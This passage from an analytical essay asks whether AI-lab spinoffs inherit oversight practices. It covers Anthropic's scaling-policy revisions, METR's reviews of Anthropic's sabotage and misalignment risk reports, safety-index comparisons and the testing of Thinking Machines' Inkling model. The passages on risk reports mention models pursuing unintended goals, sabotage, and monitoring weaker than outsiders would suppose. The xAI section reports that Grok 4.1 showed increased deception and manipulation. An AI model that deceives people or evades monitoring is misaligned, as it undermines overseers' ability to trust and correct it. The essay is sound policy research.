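Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately well-funded state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for automating AI research into one for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and another for models that could dramatically speed up progress. Version 2.2, on May 14, narrowed a security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic called a minor revision. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

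If a model crossed the first of the research thresholds, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, the company stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that this was becoming difficult to establish and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

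Version 3.0, released two weeks later, was a complete rewrite that dropped the pledge to pause unilaterally. Anthropic instead promised a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports on all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix just for commitments related to competitors.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, including if other developers were not making similar commitments, but the first version had led many people to think the company had made a binding commitment. GovAI was more sympathetic and thought it better for Anthropic to be honest than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. GovAI valued the new reports, though they rely largely on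 what the company chooses to disclose. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Parent and spinoff therefore both loosened their commitments because of competition.

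The later revisions are smaller. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the threshold for AI research meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. This threshold is harder to reach, because researchers could become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast, for example if they ran short of computing power. Anthropic also stated that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, later that month, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of risk reports and gave it a say in who conducts them. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has used version 3.4 since July 8.

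Anthropic has met some of its new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons and compared the results with those of the outside hackers it pays to look for such weaknesses. It finished in October 2026, almost three months early. A goal like this can improve safety, but it did not bar Anthropic from releasing its next model if the company missed it.

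### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

The risk reports are now the main place where Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough, and outsiders have examined several of the reports. The practice began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk that a model's own harmful actions would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

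METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it found that the February risk report's section on models automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so the outside review led the company to revise its argument.

In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's 186-page August report. Misalignment means models acting on goals that their developers did not intend, and Anthropic claimed that the risk of it causing a catastrophe was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for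 confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

So METR supported the company's conclusion more than its reasoning. If the risk is low mostly because the models are limited, the low risk is little evidence of how well Anthropic oversees them, and the conclusion could stop being true as soon as the models improve. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR changed no conclusions.

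Anthropic has since given outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and METR published two further pieces on November 5 after seeing a great deal of private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought that models in use in July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind them on trust, even though outside evaluation is meant to make trust less necessary.

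Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended share prospectus, in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In an assessment dated the day before the announcement, the company had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 probably fell short of the threshold. The two statements are compatible, and it is more cautious to declare a threshold met before any single model has clearly crossed it.

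### Anthropic's defence, and the delay of November 2026

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed nine complaints about Anthropic's recent conduct, including its heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the loss of the unilateral commitments in version 3.0. He also objected to a second, weaker framework that Anthropic had written alongside its main policy and that contained nothing binding about how the company uses models internally.

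In his reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei accepts that the company handled three of the nine badly. He defends the two frameworks as necessary for flexibility and lists steps Anthropic took in the previous year at a real cost to its business, including strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were costly but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them.

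The disputes reflect Amodei's view that Anthropic does the most good by staying ahead of other AI developers. He concedes in his November essay that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but adds that if he came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That decision would rely on the judgement of the company's leaders, whereas its first policy relied on a rule written in advance.

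They used that judgement on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). One aim of the six-week delay is to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

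This resembles what several of the founders did with GPT-2 in 2019, when they held back a model, worked on the safeguards and decided later when to release it. That habit has lasted through a change of company and nearly eight years of growing competition. The promise to stop under conditions fixed in advance, which Anthropic added in 2023, lasted less than two and a half years. A delay at the leaders' discretion is easier to keep up because they can choose a time when the company can afford it, and they can end it. This delay may have cost very little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. The delay also covers the release of models, not their development.

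### An unusual set of founders

Anthropic's founders were already worried about AI before they joined OpenAI. In 2016, while Amodei and Olah were at Google, they helped write a widely read paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. This suggests sorting, in which people who already share a concern gather at the same firm. At OpenAI, Amodei and his colleagues then built many of the practices they later took to Anthropic. When a founder helped create a practice at OpenAI, it is hard to say whether Anthropic inherited it from OpenAI or whether both companies got it from the same few people.

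Staff have continued to sort themselves between the two firms. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI* that Jan Leike, who helped to lead the company's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in 2024 and accused it of neglecting safety and breaking its promise of computing power for his team. Leike went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, although Schulman soon left for another start-up, Thinking Machines, according to the forum post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*. Amodei's story about recruits who come because of a particular practice is another example of this sorting. Anthropic's norms may survive partly because of the people it attracts, and a less famous spinoff could not count on attracting them.

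Most people who leave a lab to start a company probably have a product in mind. Suppose that one founder in twenty leaves over safety, and that 80% of those founders set up strong oversight, compared with 20% of the rest. Then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23%, of spinoffs would have it. We could at best learn about the 80% figure by studying Anthropic. We also can't estimate q1 this way, since we can't learn how often a practice survives the move from a single firm.

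The case is more informative about how inherited routines are lost. Anthropic's founders cared about oversight, had practised it, left as a team and had plenty of money, yet the company gave up its most demanding commitment when its rivals did not match it. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. Founders who care less about oversight are unlikely to hold out longer under the same pressure, but many of them will not face it. A start-up that builds products on another company's model isn't racing to train the most capable one, so a week of extra testing may do it much less harm.

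## Later startups founded by alumni of AI labs

Anthropic is by far the largest alumni startup, and dozens of others have followed it. Keenable's *51 startups by frontier-lab alumni have raised $10M+* (2026), an automated search of public web pages, found 51 startups that had each raised more than $10 million by 3 September 2026. Each had a founder from OpenAI, Google's DeepMind or Brain teams, Anthropic, Meta's AI research group, xAI or Mistral. Together they had disclosed about $74 billion of funding, and those with founders from OpenAI had raised the most.

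The number of companies is more credible than the $74 billion funding total. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by October, so the total must leave out Anthropic or much of its money. Keenable also discarded figures that were valuations rather than funding, including those for Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Mistral and Reflection AI. It is unclear whether Keenable still counted those four companies.

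TechCrunch's *The OpenAI mafia* lists 18 startups with founders from OpenAI alone. Radical Ventures, which invests in the field, reports in *The Rise of the NeoLab* that more than 40 new AI labs raised $40 billion in three years, but its count isn't limited to labs whose founders worked at a frontier lab.

More companies have appeared since Keenable's search. *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported one in October. *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) described another that was still negotiating with investors. About fifty is therefore a reasonable minimum for late 2026, and the true number is probably higher because some startups keep their funding secret.

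### Startups that release models and startups that use them

Some of these companies barely count as spinoffs because they are hardly in their parents' industry. Warp Sciences plans an automated American laboratory for the drug chemistry that companies now outsource to China. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that Wang, a researcher leaving OpenAI, was seeking $200 million in July for a drug-discovery company that had no name or product. According to TechCentral.ie, former OpenAI and DeepMind staff started Periodic Labs to build autonomous laboratories, and another company, whose founders came from Anthropic and DeepMind, is designing chips with AI.

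Many lab norms have no direct use in such companies. A firm that sells drug molecules releases no model, so nobody there needs the power to delay a release. A firm that builds an app on Claude or GPT benefits from the tests Anthropic or OpenAI ran, wherever its founders used to work. Other norms could still matter a good deal. Somebody should review what AI agents do when they control laboratory equipment, and an automated chemistry lab needs a way to refuse dangerous orders. A company could do both without writing a safety framework, so a researcher would have to ask about these practices directly.

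At the other extreme is Mirendil, which wants to sell AI that improves AI. Anthropic considers this ability dangerous enough to set a separate threshold for it. *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mirendil's two founders left Anthropic after barely a year. Mirendil may therefore be a case where the norms matter most but the founders had little time to absorb them.

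### What the companies have published

The best comparative source is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine AI developers up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts then graded the companies. The index includes xAI and Mistral but not Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI or Periodic Labs.

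In the table, "nothing published" means the institute found nothing public, though the company may still do it privately. "Does not do it" means the company has said it doesn't. "Not rated" means the institute did not assess the company. The entries for Thinking Machines come from its own documents. DeepSeek and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, are included for comparison because their founders did not come from a frontier lab.

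| Company | Founders' former posts | Safety framework | Test results before release | Outside testing | Power to stop a release | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI: chief scientist | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Founded after the Seoul summit |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI: chief technology officer, senior researchers | Outline only; stop conditions promised | Summary, July 2026 | Four organisations | Not specified in its outline | Founded after the Seoul summit |
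| xAI | OpenAI: co-founder; DeepMind, Google, OpenAI: researchers | Published | Published, with gaps | Nothing published | Framework names no decision-maker | Seoul; safety chapter of EU code |
| Mistral | DeepMind, Meta: researchers | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Seoul; EU code |
| Reflection AI | DeepMind: researchers | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Did not sign at Seoul |
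| Periodic Labs | OpenAI: research vice president; DeepMind: researcher | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Founded after the Seoul summit |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Nothing published | Did not sign at Seoul |
| Z.ai | Tsinghua University | Nothing published | Nothing published | Does not do it | Nothing published | Seoul |

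Mistral and Z.ai were among the developers that promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but neither had published one by June 2026. Signing such a pledge is evidently weak evidence that a company has the corresponding routine, regardless of who founded it.

xAI is a spinoff only on a generous reading. Elon Musk, its main founder, helped to start OpenAI but left its board in 2018, five years before he founded xAI, and had been running other companies throughout. TechCrunch counts xAI as an OpenAI alumni startup because another of its founders, Kyle Kosic, had worked there. Keenable treats it as a frontier lab in its own right, and so as a possible parent.

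Of the two alumni startups in the table that the institute rated, xAI has published more. It runs some of the tests that other labs run, but the reviewers thought its thresholds had little force because no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about release. They also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI's report on its Grok 4.1 model recorded an increase in deception and manipulation. The company had set no formal threshold for either, and it released the model.

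According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, with a stated aim of helping society and the environment, and gave up that status 13 months later, in May 2024. Musk did not take this legal form from OpenAI, which was not a benefit corporation in 2023. SpaceX, another of his companies, bought xAI in February 2026.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, and started Safe Superintelligence the next month (Axios, *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*, 2025). He and his co-founders announced that the company would have a single product, a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. Under this plan, the company would release no model until it had built a safe superintelligence, which is an extreme form of the oversight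 norm of delaying a release.

It also means that tests before public release could come too late. If a model is dangerous, Safe Superintelligence's own staff will be exposed to it first, so the company needs checks on models it uses internally. OpenAI was not strong on these. It told the institute that outside testers had finished their work only after the model had been widely used inside the company. Sutskever would therefore have to improve on his old employer's practice rather than copy it.

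Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind to found Reflection AI in 2024, and have said they want to build frontier models that anyone can download. Testing before release matters more than usual for such models because a developer can't recall a model that people have already copied. Liam Fedus of OpenAI and Ekin Dogus Cubuk of DeepMind founded Periodic Labs in 2025. A framework for releasing general-purpose models would suit Periodic Labs poorly, so an empty row for it is less informative than one for Reflection AI.

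### How Thinking Machines tested its first model

Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* names six founders of the company, led by Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024. John Schulman, another founder, had spent several months at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, so Klepper would have recorded OpenAI as the parent and Anthropic as a secondary parent.

In July 2026 the company released Inkling, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test:

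- Staff tested for knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, for willingness to help with harmful requests, and for responses to harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages.
- Four outside organisations tested the model before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and cyberattack skills, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
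- Staff retrained copies of the model to comply with harmful requests, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same, and then repeated the tests for dangerous abilities.

Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of other downloadable models. Under this relative standard, if every developer may match the most dangerous model already available and add a little, the acceptable level of risk can keep rising without anyone breaking a rule. The company accepts that matching existing models is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. It has promised a fuller framework that will include conditions for stopping, but it tested Inkling, its first model, before setting a rule about which results would prevent a release.

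The details suggest that much of this did not come with the founders, although it looks much like what a frontier lab does. Thinking Machines credits OpenAI for the framework behind the retraining test. OpenAI published that work in August 2025, when it released downloadable models of its own, almost a year after Murati left. Her company could have learned the method from the paper, or from someone it hired later.

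Thinking Machines' choice of outside testers also resembles Meta's more than that of its main parent, OpenAI. Three of its four testers (Scale AI, Handshake AI and Apollo Research) also tested Meta's Muse Spark, according to the Future of Life Institute. Of the four, only Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Thinking Machines and Meta may simply have hired from the same small market.

The "model spec", a document that sets out how a model should behave, is a better candidate for inheritance. Scale AI used one to judge Inkling's answers. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024, while Murati and Schulman still worked there. But Meta has since promised a document with the same name, so the term is no longer distinctive.

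Thinking Machines has published less detail than its founders' old lab. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) covers its safety findings in a few paragraphs, and the software developer Simon Willison remarked that the document was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. The founders might have brought the habit of testing but not of documenting the results at length. A small company with a weaker model also has fewer findings to report and fewer people to write them up.

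### Developers without founders from a frontier lab

If founders carry oversight norms, alumni startups should score higher on the index than developers whose founders never worked at a frontier lab. The index scores companies from 0 to 4.3. Among the alumni startups, Anthropic scored 2.66, xAI 0.65 and Mistral 0.33, averaging 1.21. The three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, averaged 0.74. The alumni startups' apparent advantage comes from Anthropic alone, since the other two average 0.49, less than the Chinese developers.

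The scores partly measure how willing a company is to answer questions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Those four averaged 0.58, compared with 1.83 for the five that did. Companies with good practices have more reason to reply, but a company that had decent private checks and didn't reply would still score badly. The index also counts support for a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence for now, which is closer to a political position than a routine.

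Chinese companies differ from American and European startups in other ways. The institute points out that Chinese developers work under binding national rules and have less occasion to make voluntary promises. Fortune (2026) adds that they do not compete for the same staff as the American labs. Law or the labour market could therefore explain a gap between the two groups, even if the founders had no effect.

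Running the same test on several models avoids some of these problems. Thinking Machines reports scores on FORTRESS, which measures how well a model resists dangerous requests. Inkling scored 78.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 82.4%, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 71.3% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro 36.0%. But Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the chipmaker Nvidia, scored 77.6%, so a developer doesn't need founders from a frontier lab to score about as well as Inkling. On StrongREJECT, a similar test, all five models scored between 98.5% and 98.7%. Refusals are also a feature of the product, so they are little evidence of who in the company can stop a release.

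These data give no usable estimate of q1 or q0. For safety frameworks, q0 is the chance that a spinoff has one if its founders left a lab without one. Anthropic, xAI and Mistral all started before September 2023, when no lab had a framework. Two of the three now have one, which gives q0 = 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Reflection AI might also count, since its founders left DeepMind shortly before it published its framework in May 2024.

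We can estimate q1 only from founders who left after their lab had a framework, as those of Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Periodic Labs did. Of these companies, only Thinking Machines has an entry in the table. It counts as a yes if an outline is enough and as a no if a framework must include conditions for stopping, so q1 is either 100% or 0%, based on one company.

Having a framework is associated with signing at Seoul at least as closely as with being an alumni startup. Of the nine companies in the index, five of the seven that signed have published a framework, and neither of the two that did not sign has one. Two of the three alumni startups have a framework, as do three of the six other developers, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

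Researchers could learn more by studying practices that differ between the parent labs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their whistleblower policies and detailed documents on how their models should behave, while Google DeepMind publishes neither. If founders inherit such practices, startups from OpenAI and Anthropic should adopt them more often than startups from Google DeepMind. The evidence so far fits this prediction but covers only one company on each side. Thinking Machines has a model spec, and Mistral has published nothing comparable.

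### Laws that apply whoever the founder is

Laws are making the comparison harder. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines two levels of developer. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

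Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess it. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and to have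 independent experts test models that pose systemic risk, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or no suitable expert is available.

Inkling shows how a startup can fall between the two. A common estimate of training effort is six operations for each active parameter (a weight the model uses at a given step) and each token (a fragment of text or other data). Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, so the main training run took about

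6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

This estimate is just above the European threshold and about a ninth of the Californian one. Unless later training was enormous or the company has trained a much larger model, SB 53 did not require the company to test Inkling or publish anything. European law probably did require an assessment, but the estimate is so close to the threshold that the true figure could be below it.

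xAI is in a different position because SpaceX's revenue counts towards the $500 million. Safe Superintelligence might pass the computing threshold without anyone outside knowing, but a company with nothing to sell can't be a large frontier developer. Neither can an independent startup founded in 2026, since it had no revenue the year before. Wang's drug company and Warp Sciences are therefore exempt from the framework requirement this year, however much computing power they buy, and the same goes for any other company so young.

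Mistral's record is harder to judge because the company may have a framework that the public has never seen. By signing the European code, it agreed to have a framework for any model that poses systemic risk and to give that framework to the Commission. The code requires it to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce the risk.

The legal deadlines have already affected companies that are not spinoffs. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. As more startups cross the legal thresholds, the useful evidence of inherited routines will come from startups still below them and from optional practices, such as giving someone other than the chief executive the power to stop a release.

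### Who leaves to start a company

Most of the founders named here had been researchers or had led research. The main exceptions are Murati and Weil, who had been OpenAI's head of product before he ran its science work. Many of the founders were senior enough to have seen decisions about releases, whereas the associates who founded law firms had not seen votes on partnership. But seeing those decisions would not have given the founders the experience of being the person whose job was to object.

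Two founders of Thinking Machines had led safety work at OpenAI. Lilian Weng ran a safety team, and John Schulman took charge of alignment for a few months after Jan Leike resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded Safe Superintelligence, had led a safety team at OpenAI with Leike. This experience may help explain why the two companies talk more about safety than most, though their founders could have held the same views before they joined OpenAI.

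Other safety staff have gone to organisations that check AI companies from outside. Beth Barnes left OpenAI's alignment team and founded what became METR. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and then DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, started a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies to account.

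A few alumni startups have made AI oversight their business. Tom McGrath, who studied the inner workings of neural networks at DeepMind, co-founded Goodfire, which sells tools for studying them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which are sensible precautions when people move between the labs and their assessors.

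Nobody has counted where departing safety staff go, and the examples here are well-known people, so the pattern could be weaker than it looks. But there are good reasons to expect it. Someone who thinks labs test too little can influence several of them by joining an evaluator, and evaluation takes far less money than training a rival model. Investors in a new AI company want growth. Wang's were ready to value his company at $2 billion before it had a name, which suggests that they were paying for his ability and OpenAI's reputation. They could hardly have examined his plans for oversight in detail.

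If safety specialists mostly go to evaluators, a study of spinoffs will underestimate how far the labs' norms have spread. Barnes took her knowledge of testing with her when she left OpenAI, and Anthropic later drew on it through METR. A startup can now hire an evaluator, as Thinking Machines did, instead of having a founder who knows how to run the tests. The same evaluators will also work for developers with no lab alumni, which raises q0 and makes inheritance harder to detect.

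A startup can pay an outside evaluator to run tests, but only the startup can commit to acting on the results. Outside testers also depend on the developer for access and often for payment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both offer to pay their testers, which the institute's reviewers saw as a limit on the testers' independence.

### Founders who go back

Alumni startups raise money easily but have trouble keeping their best people, according to Verdict. Thinking Machines lost three of its six founders within a year of starting. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, together with Sam Schoenholz, an early employee. Fortune reported that at least two other researchers were leaving within days, one of them for OpenAI.

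The founders Klepper studied who left Olds or Fairchild seldom had the choice of returning, since few of their old employers were in a position to win them back with a better offer. People move in both directions between AI labs and their spinoffs, so they can also bring practices back to the parent. If OpenAI and Thinking Machines become more alike after 2026, part of the reason may be what Zoph and Metz learned at the startup and brought back to OpenAI.

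The departures are also a small test of whether a routine depends on particular founders. Thinking Machines tested Inkling and hired four outside organisations without Zoph, Metz or Tulloch. It released the model six months after Zoph and Metz had left. Either the remaining founders knew enough to organise the work, or the company got what it needed from published methods and people it could hire.
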